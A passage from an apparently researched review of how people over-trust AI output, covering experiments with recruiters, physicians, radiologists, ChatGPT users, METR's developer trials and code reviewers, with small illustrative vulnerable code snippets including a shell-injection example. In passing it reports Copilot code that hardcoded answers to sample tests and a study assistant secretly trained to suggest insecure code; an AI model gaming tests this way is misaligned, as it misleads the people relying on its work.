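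"Falling asleep" also doesn't describe the group with the 85% algorithm well, because they spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. If they had copied every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%, so their changes to the algorithm's advice must have introduced more mistakes than they removed. Recruiters whose recommendations were always correct still rejected about 15% of them. More experienced recruiters gained less from these perfect recommendations than inexperienced ones did.

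In the model, a person who makes an effort will find the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong on more than a quarter of the applications. Thinking harder could lead them to replace a correct recommendation with their own mistake. In the BCG case, by contrast, most consultants could have found the right answer themselves, so depending on GPT-4 did them more harm.

Popular accounts of the experiment can make the result sound stronger than it was. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In Dell'Acqua's results, the group with the 85% algorithm did slightly better than the group with no AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

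### Physicians given false diagnoses

A more direct way to study overreliance is to insert errors into only some of the AI's answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual references.

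Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians graded the diagnoses and reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with altered advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with altered advice.

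These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, and all six cases count equally, the difference on those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so not everyone saw the errors.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the wrong advice made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. If unaided physicians would have scored 73%, the correct advice helped a great deal, and the mixture of correct and wrong advice made no difference overall. If they would have scored 85%, the correct advice didn't help and the wrong advice did harm. The trial reports the physicians' accuracy but not how sure they were.

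*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another medical study that did have a baseline. In a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals, incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy below the baseline, as GPT-4 did for the consultants. Correct advice raised accuracy considerably.

Specialists can also misread the kind of image they read every day. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

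| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was correct. It made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists then gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. The researchers had chosen the suggestions, so the error rate of 12 in 40 does not measure how often a working system would mislead a radiologist.

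## Why AI help raises confidence more than accuracy

The consultants in the BCG case could have found GPT-4's mistake by reading the interviews closely. A reviewer without the relevant knowledge can't check the work this way, but still forms some degree of confidence in it. Psychologists trace this confidence to cues, which are features of the work, or of the experience of doing it, that people treat as signs of quality.

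### Judging work by its appearance

Suppose a shop owner with no programming training asks an AI system for a sign-in page. A security specialist would check how the code stores passwords. The owner doesn't know that this matters, so they answer easier questions instead, such as whether the explanation makes sense, whether it sounds like an expert wrote it, whether the page loads, and whether any of this was difficult. If the answers are reassuring, the owner feels confident and sees no reason to investigate, so they are unlikely to learn anything that would lower their confidence.

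These are sensible questions to ask about another person's work, but much less useful for AI output:

| Cue | Why it helps with human work | Why AI output has it even when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent writing | People often write awkwardly about things they don't understand | A language model writes smoothly on almost any subject |
| Length and detail | Detail takes time and usually some knowledge | Extra paragraphs cost a model almost nothing |
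| Familiar technical terms | People tend to learn the terms along with the subject | The model's training text is full of them |
| Code that runs | Getting a program to run means solving part of the problem | An AI system can rewrite a program until it stops crashing |
| Ease of finishing | Struggling is often a sign of a mistake | The AI does the difficult part, so the user rarely struggles |

Trusting code that looks polished can therefore work for human code but fail for AI code. Suppose that 60 of every 100 functions are sound. When people write them, 48 sound functions and 12 flawed ones look polished, so a polished function is sound 80% of the time. If an AI system makes all 100 look polished, a polished function is sound only 60% of the time. A reviewer who still relies on polish will accept every function with 80% confidence and be right 60% of the time, a calibration gap of 20 percentage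 points.

Ease may matter most because it affects whether people check at all. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in research on AI use, in which instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check, especially if they are novices.

### Longer explanations and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of wording and length separately. In the study, 301 people saw answers from AI models, usually with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Some questions were trivia, and others were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects that most participants didn't know enough to answer alone.

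A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which researchers can treat as the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. If you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time on the multiple-choice questions and 78% on the trivia. The 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations mostly failed to convey the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

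Part of the reason is that, for the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's most likely answer and then asked the model to explain it, so even a near-guess came with an argument in its favour.

In a second experiment, with the other 179 people, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. For one model, GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were most confident after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident with none. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

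People responded sensibly when the model expressed doubt. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, those ratings were more accurate. This was a simulation using existing responses, so nobody used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. Matching the wording also didn't improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which one is right. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

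The size of the overconfidence depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were uncertain, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. The same confidence would have been less excessive on easier questions.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge their own performance with AI help, rather than how well they judge the AI's answers. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, an American entrance exam, using ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they had to message at least once per question. Afterwards they estimated that they had answered 16.5 correctly, on average, but the true average was 13.0.

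Much of the participants' error came from overestimating ChatGPT. They thought it would have answered 17.7 questions correctly on its own, but it averaged 13.7. They were right to think that they had done slightly worse than ChatGPT alone. By their own descriptions, 145 of the 246 had relied on it heavily, pasting in questions and taking the answers without much scrutiny.

In the second study, some participants worked without AI, and the researchers promised everyone a small bonus for estimating their score accurately.

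| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in correct answers, from 0 to 100 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers, from 0 to 100 | 83 | 73 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of those scores by 3.5, so it did not make them overestimate more. People with ChatGPT made fewer mistakes, but they were about 10 points more confident in the mistakes they did make.

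The first study had suggested a larger effect. Fernandes and colleagues compared its participants with 3,543 people from an earlier study without AI and, using a statistical model, estimated about twice as much upward bias in the ChatGPT group. They attribute the different result in the second study to its smaller sample. But the second study is the fairer comparison, because the same researchers recruited both groups and promised both the bonus. However, 43 of the 48 people they excluded from it came from the group without AI, and most exclusions were for finishing too quickly.

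In both studies, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlations were about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Participants rated their own understanding, so someone who tends to think highly of themselves would overrate both their knowledge of AI and their score.

### Confidence after a chatbot's wrong answer

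Those studies didn't control which questions ChatGPT got wrong, so they may also have been the ones that people found hard. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided this problem by deciding at random whether the chatbot would be right. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

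Participants with a chatbot could choose whether to consult it and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or a wrong one that sounded confident, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Compared with working without AI, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they got the puzzle wrong.

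Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from giving a calculator a sum to do, where the person still controls the reasoning. But it's impossible to tell from the accuracy figures alone how much people thought. Someone who thought about the puzzle, was still unsure and decided to trust the chatbot would produce the same result as someone who copied the answer without reading it.

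PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* puts accuracy at about 31% when the chatbot was wrong, which implies about 46% without AI and 71% when the chatbot was right. The chatbot was wrong half the time, according to *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026), so average accuracy with it would have been about 51%. This is slightly better than without it, so a small increase in confidence would have been justified overall. The researchers say that surrender "is not inherently irrational", since relying on a better system could improve people's decisions.

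In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. The chatbot's wrong answers still lowered their accuracy, so carelessness or a lack of feedback can't fully explain why people followed them. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who enjoyed thinking hard or did better on a reasoning test were less likely to.

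### Mistaking access for knowledge

People may also come to feel that they know what the AI supplied, an idea that comes from research on search engines. In nine experiments reported in *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015), people who searched the internet for explanations then rated their own knowledge more highly, even on unrelated questions. The researchers concluded that people mistake access to information for personal understanding.

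Reading useful explanations could also make people feel knowledgeable, even if they hadn't searched for them. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) tested this by giving some participants the same explanations without a search. Those who had searched still rated their ability to explain things more highly, so the content alone did not account for the effect.

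The same thing could happen with an AI assistant. A manager who has received clear answers to ten questions about a sales model may feel able to judge the next model. That would be a mistake if the manager learned as little as the BCG consultants apparently did from using ChatGPT for data science.

A more recent experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), did not find such an illusion. In it, 704 people in five groups, one without AI and four with different forms of AI help, predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. On average, every group did better than it had predicted. People without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions and those with ordinary AI help by 0.53, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

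### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Experts can also misjudge how AI affects their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task.

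Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated a 20% reduction, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The developers knew their projects very well, but they did each task only once, so they had to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. If work with AI felt easier, they may have taken that as a sign that it was quicker. The trial measured speed, so it doesn't show whether they were also overconfident about the quality of their code.

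The slowdown is now out of date. METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported these results alongside the earlier one:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
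| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but considers these estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people who preferred working with AI.

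An outside analysis of the new data suggests that the developers' expectations had some predictive value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

Self-reported gains have grown much larger than these. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, the median estimates were that AI had made respondents three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

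These gains could still be partly real. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. But he assumes that each line of code is as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

The 2025 slowdown therefore shouldn't be used as evidence about current tools. Nothing in the later experiment contradicts the gap between perceived and actual speed, but that finding still rests on 16 people. METR says it knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with experimental results for the same developers.

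### Whether people really misjudge their work

People may be confident in wrong AI answers because the AI is usually right. If it is right 90% of the time and a reviewer can't tell which answers are wrong, the reviewer should be 90% sure of every answer, including the wrong ones. In that case, high confidence in a wrong answer isn't a sign of poor judgement. On the logic problems, accuracy rose from 49% without AI to 67% with ChatGPT, but people with ChatGPT estimated that they had answered 86% of the questions correctly. The AI usually being right could explain some of these results, but not why people overestimated their scores.

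AI help seems to raise confidence more than accuracy on tasks the model does badly. A wrong answer can be just as fluent and detailed as a right one, so users stay confident while their accuracy falls, as happened when Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers. On tasks the model does better than its users, accuracy can rise as much as confidence, as it did in the second ChatGPT study.

Overconfidence can also be a statistical illusion. Suppose everyone in a group has the ability to score 13 on a test and estimates 13, but luck spreads their actual scores from 10 to 16. Those who scored 10 seem to have overestimated by 3 points and those who scored 16 seem to have underestimated by 3, although everyone judged their ability correctly. This is regression to the mean, and it can produce the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most. It can also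 distort comparisons that include only people who did badly, such as the security ratings from Stanford participants who wrote insecure code.

Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model designed to reduce this problem and found a Dunning–Kruger effect among people without AI, but no clear sign of one among those using ChatGPT. Luck also can't explain why a whole group overestimates, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out in the average.

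In Moore and Healy's theory, people's estimates of their scores fall between what they expected and what they actually scored, which can explain an average overestimate. The METR developers fit this pattern. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterward estimated that it had saved 20%, when it had actually slowed them down by 19%, so they had learned very little from doing the work.

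The results of the first ChatGPT study do not fit this theory. Participants expected to score 16.0 with ChatGPT but scored 13.0, so the theory predicts that they would lower their estimate afterward. Instead, their average estimate rose to 16.5. The increase is small and could be due to chance, but answering 20 questions with ChatGPT clearly did not make their estimates more realistic. The cue explanation would predict this if ChatGPT's wrong answers seemed as convincing as its right ones.

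## Why reviews miss flaws in AI output

A reviewer who doubts a piece of work can still miss its flaws. Some flaws don't show when the program runs, and others come from a missing line. Finding either kind takes time the reviewer may not have.

### Where reviewers look

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to record where 32 software practitioners looked, and for how long, while they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the original code before AI assistants were common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included a prompt with each label. The same passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

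People looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line passage, but made almost no difference on very short passages. Many participants also said they read labelled code more thoroughly, but the label did not change how far their eyes jumped between resting points. The researchers used this distance to measure thoroughness because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. It doesn't measure how hard someone is thinking, so the extra time may still have been useful. The researchers planted faults in all four files but did not measure how many people found them.

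In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, 20 minutes to repair each of three Java projects in which Copilot's code contained 12 bugs in total. The 14 who knew that the code came from Copilot fixed 57.7% of the bugs, and the other 14 fixed 44.6% (p = 0.04). In the second group, 11 people did not realise that an AI tool had written the code.

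Knowing the source seems to have helped, but even the informed group left more than 40% of the bugs in place, even though their only task was to find and fix them. Some may have noticed a bug but run out of time to fix it.

### What running the code reveals

In a study by Tang and colleagues, participants ran the code an average of 7.5 times per task and used a debugger, which steps through a program line by line, only 2.4 times. Running a program is quick and catches many functional errors, because anyone can see a wrong total or a crash.

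Most vulnerabilities don't show up this way. Suppose a shop's website uses this function to show customers their invoices:

```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    return database.find_invoice(invoice_id)
```

Maria logs in, opens her own invoice, number 1042, and sees the right amount. If she changes the number to 1043, she sees someone else's invoice, because the function never checks who owns an invoice.

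If the shop has 1,000 customers with ten invoices each, the site should show each customer 10 invoices and refuse the other 9,990. An owner trying out the site will naturally open invoices that the customer is allowed to see, and all of them will load. Trying to open another customer's invoice even once would expose the flaw, but someone has to think of doing it. Other vulnerabilities, such as passwords stored as plain text, don't affect what the user sees.

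The hostname check that all 44 Java developers left out is a real case of this, since every one of their connections worked.

Code can also pass every sample test without solving the general problem. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, Copilot's code contained a series of conditions that returned the answers to the sample problems. Several participants noticed this by reading the code, though one wondered at first whether the numbers had some special meaning.

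Reviewers may rely more on tests when they think a machine wrote the code. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a change was labeled as machine-generated. Checking the tests is a reasonable way to look for functional errors, but it is much less useful for finding vulnerabilities unless someone who knows about security wrote the tests.

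### Why a missing safeguard is harder to see

Suppose the invoice function did check ownership but got the check wrong:

```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = database.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.owner == user:
        raise PermissionError("Not your invoice")
    return invoice
```

The third line should use `!=`, meaning "is not equal to". As written, the function blocks Maria from opening her own invoice the first time she clicks on it, and a reader can see that the condition contradicts the error message. The earlier version gives neither clue, so a reviewer can find its flaw only if they already know that a function like this needs an ownership check.

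Some reviewers check code against the prompt that produced it. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt in the label, and seven of those treated it as a requirement that the code had to meet. Checking against the prompt can reveal that a function does something other than what was asked, but it can't reveal that a safeguard is missing if the prompt never mentioned it.

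Software engineers often leave security out of their prompts even when they know about it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers, then watched them complete security-related tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them put a security requirement in the first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant vulnerability in the interview. The researchers conclude that AI assistants shift engineers' thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it, when that thinking competes with time pressure. Some engineers partly compensated by routinely asking the assistant, once the code worked, whether any security concerns remained.

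Expert teams with extensive tests miss omissions too. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists bugs that Sumner's team had fixed in Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In one case, a missing instruction to release memory made every call to a certain function waste about 6.5 kilobytes, which is too little to notice after one call but adds up to about 6.5 gigabytes after a million. The team already ran a memory checker on every change and had many tests for such leaks.

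Reviewers therefore miss omissions in human code as well as AI code. None of these researchers compared how often people overlook a missing safeguard with how often they overlook a faulty one, so it is unknown how much harder omissions are to spot in AI code.

### What checking costs

In October 2025, Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who had used AI at work, mostly software developers, for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Of these, 38% said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, while 27% said it takes less. Most (61%) agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable".

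The survey is better known for two other figures, that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code and that only 48% always check it. Both figures separate developers who completely agreed with a statement from everyone else. Only 4% completely agreed with "I trust that AI code is functionally correct", so the 96% includes those who somewhat agreed. The 48% completely agreed with "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" (saving it to the project's shared history). Apparently another 27% somewhat agreed, and only 14% disagreed.

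Sonar's survey found that nearly half of developers don't always check AI code. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* drops the word "always" and reports that they don't check it. The survey doesn't support that, because this group could include developers who check nine changes out of ten. Sonar also has an interest in the result, since it sells a code-checking tool and promotes it alongside the findings.

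Distrust and incomplete checking often go together. In the survey, 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code and 52% don't claim to check it every time, so at least 48% must be in both groups. Some of them may have good reasons for not always checking. Respondents used AI for prototypes as well as critical services, and a prototype that will be deleted next week may not need careful review.

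Company records give a better picture of what reviewers do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main program. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

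Total volume grew faster, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to every 100 pull requests:

| | Before | April 2026 |
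|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes went through without any human review. Automated AI review covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, so the middle row doesn't show how many reviews were superficial.

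Developers at the company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before. The share they merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The researchers see no sudden drop in quality but warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so these records don't distinguish an undiscovered vulnerability from sound code.

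Reviewers at this company were no more lenient with AI code than with human code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company attributed to AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

Evidence from other projects is mixed:

- *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor.
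- In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than human ones, though projects merged the agents' work faster.
- *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) gives a median of 0.03 hours, less than two minutes, to merge agents' performance improvements, compared with 2.65 hours for people's. Someone may have read the agents' code before submitting it.
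- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) puts the review rate for AI pull requests typically about 8 percentage points below the rate for others. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

In the last of these studies, human comments per thousand lines also fell for every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI use. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but the rate would also fall if they left the same number of comments on longer changes.

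### How attention drops when the output is usually right

Long before AI could write code, psychologists studied people who supervise machines. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed that research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They define complacency as monitoring a system too little, which happens mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no warning (errors of omission). Both experts and beginners make these errors. Practice alone did not eliminate complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

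Researchers have directly tested for errors of commission with AI output. The physicians who received false diagnoses from ChatGPT and the consultants who received the wrong brand from GPT-4 both did worse than their comparison groups. There is less evidence on errors of omission, such as assuming that nothing is missing because an AI security review flagged nothing.

AI studies only partly support the claim that attention declines as a system becomes more reliable. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters spent less time on each application when their algorithm was more accurate, but still at least as much as recruiters working without AI. Bappy and colleagues observed that engineers trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally, as would be expected if trust came from the tool's general record. That study had only 15 participants, so it is weak evidence.

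In a related study, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

If the same rates applied to code, reviewers checking a batch of 1,000 programs would miss 35 flawed ones if 500 were flawed, and 3 if 10 were flawed. The second batch would still be much safer to use, but each flaw in it would be about four times as likely to be missed. Many review experiments would therefore underestimate the miss rate at work. In the experiments on AI data analysis, most or all of the items were flawed, whereas a reviewer at work may see dozens of good changes before a bad one.

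This part of the argument is an analogy between image search and code review. People searching an image for a tool know what it looks like and decide within seconds, while a code reviewer may spend minutes looking for a flaw without knowing what form it takes. The effect could be weaker in code review because reviewers have more time to think, or stronger because they have no clear target. An experimenter could test this by giving some reviewers a batch of programs in which half are flawed and others a batch in which 2% are.

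### A million lines and one engineer

In May 2026, Sumner used AI to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a year. He finished in 11 days by running about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

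The resulting pull request added more than a million lines. Reading them nonstop at one line per second would take eleven and a half days. Sumner instead monitored the workflows, checked their output for problems and changed the instructions when he found any. At least two other instances of Claude reviewed each piece of code for mistakes, seeing only the proposed change and not the reasoning behind it. They caught some serious errors in code that had compiled, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

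Sumner had unusually good checks. The old program defined the correct behaviour, and its test suite made about a million checks that worked on either version. Rust also rejects many memory errors before a program can run. He had written the first version of Bun himself, so he knew where to expect trouble. Someone who asks an AI system for a new booking website has no old version to compare it with. If the AI also writes the tests, they may fail to check for safeguards that the code lacks.

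According to Sumner, Claude Code has used the new version of Bun since June and "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found that his copy of Claude Code contained a Bun version number newer than any official release, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the new version. The lack of complaints is good evidence that the program works in everyday use, but much weaker evidence that it has no vulnerabilities, because ordinary users have no reason to trigger them.

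### Believing the work is sound, or accepting it despite doubts

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. About 12% of them produced code, documents or other finished items. In those conversations, users gave more direction, for instance by stating their goal more often (up 14.7 percentage points), but examined the answers less. They were less likely to point out missing context (down 5.2 points), check facts (down 3.7) or question the reasoning (down 3.1).

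Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as finished. It also notes that they may have tested the code or shown the document to a colleague after the conversation, where Anthropic could not see it. A user who asks no questions may be satisfied, or may have doubts but too little time to pursue them.

Every record of what reviewers accept has the same ambiguity. Most of the Java developers said their insecure code was secure, so they apparently believed it was. At least 48% of Sonar's respondents have some doubt about AI code but still don't always check it. Both kinds of reviewer can approve the same flawed change, but they need different help.

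A reviewer who wrongly believes the invoice page is safe needs to see it fail, for instance by watching a colleague open another customer's invoice. Extra time would not help much, because they would probably spend it opening more invoices that work. A reviewer who already has doubts gains little from a warning that AI makes mistakes. They need fewer changes to review, a quicker way to check them, or a manager who accepts that a rejection will delay the release.

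A company could distinguish overconfidence from approval despite doubts by asking reviewers to record how sure they are each time they approve a change. If reviewers tend to be highly confident when they approve flawed changes, they are overconfident. If their confidence is low, they are approving work they already suspect is flawed, and the company should look at their workload first. But a non-expert with serious doubts and time to investigate may still not know which inputs to test.

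## What expertise and review aids change

Expertise should help a reviewer decide which inputs to test, but it can mean years of programming, security training, subject knowledge, or familiarity with AI tools. Each predicts something different about how people review AI output.

### Years of programming

Bappy and colleagues tested whether secure work depends on when an engineer's career began. They grouped 15 engineers by whether they started before 2022, in 2022 or 2023, or later. In the 14 coding sessions, most people chose one of three tasks: write a function that updates a user's profile, set up a new project, or fix a file-upload bug that mixed up different users' files. The instructions did not mention security.

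Only two engineers caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out. One, with two years' experience, saw that the AI's profile function took the user's ID from the request instead of the login session. Anyone could have changed another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other, with three years' experience, asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. It raised denial-of-service attacks, which overload a site with requests, and he said he had not thought of those.

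One of the six engineers in the oldest cohort succeeded, as did one of the four in the middle cohort, but none of the four in the newest did. Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience did not reliably predict secure results, but two successes are too few to reveal a pattern. No participant had more than five years' experience, and participants worked on different tasks. The cohort labels are also doubtful, since two engineers in the "before 2022" group had only two years' experience when the study began in late 2025.

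The study is more useful for showing that the engineers all left security until the review. Someone who writes the profile function by hand has to decide where the user's ID comes from, and may think about impersonation while deciding. When an AI system writes it, the reviewer sees a finished function and has to notice that there was a decision to make.

### Security students who submitted insecure code

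Security training did not reliably prompt people to look for flaws either. In *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), 61 undergraduates in a security class, 51 of whom had already completed security coursework, used a coding assistant that the researchers had secretly trained to suggest insecure code. The researchers' system, Bifröst, also logs the students' choices and reports vulnerabilities back to them.

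One task was to encrypt data with AES. The assistant suggested a mode called ECB, which encrypts each 16-byte block separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and an eavesdropper can see which parts repeat. The other task was to run a Linux command from Python, and the assistant suggested an option called `shell=True`. A function that uses it might contain this line:

```python
subprocess.run("ping " + address, shell=True)
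```

If someone enters `example.com; cat passwords.txt` as the address, the computer contacts the site and then prints the password file.

On the encryption task, 58 of the 61 students submitted the insecure code, and on the command task, 60 did. Beforehand, 31 students said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, but 28 of them still submitted the insecure encryption. Of the three who avoided it, two had named a secure mode in their prompts. Only one student replaced the insecure encryption suggestion, and only that student removed `shell=True`.

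Park and colleagues note that all three students who avoided the encryption flaw came from the group that distrusted AI code, and they call a critical attitude a crucial first step. This is weak evidence, because if distrust made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The study also had no comparison group without security training, so it cannot show that the coursework was useless. In the Stanford experiment, people who had taken a security class did much better on the directory task.

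People may not use what they learned in training unless something reminds them. Yardim and colleagues tested a reminder on 80 freelance developers with an average of nine years' experience. They randomly assigned each developer to receive an instruction to store passwords securely, an instruction to use an AI tool, both instructions or neither. The security instruction significantly raised security scores, and adding the AI instruction did not weaken its effect.

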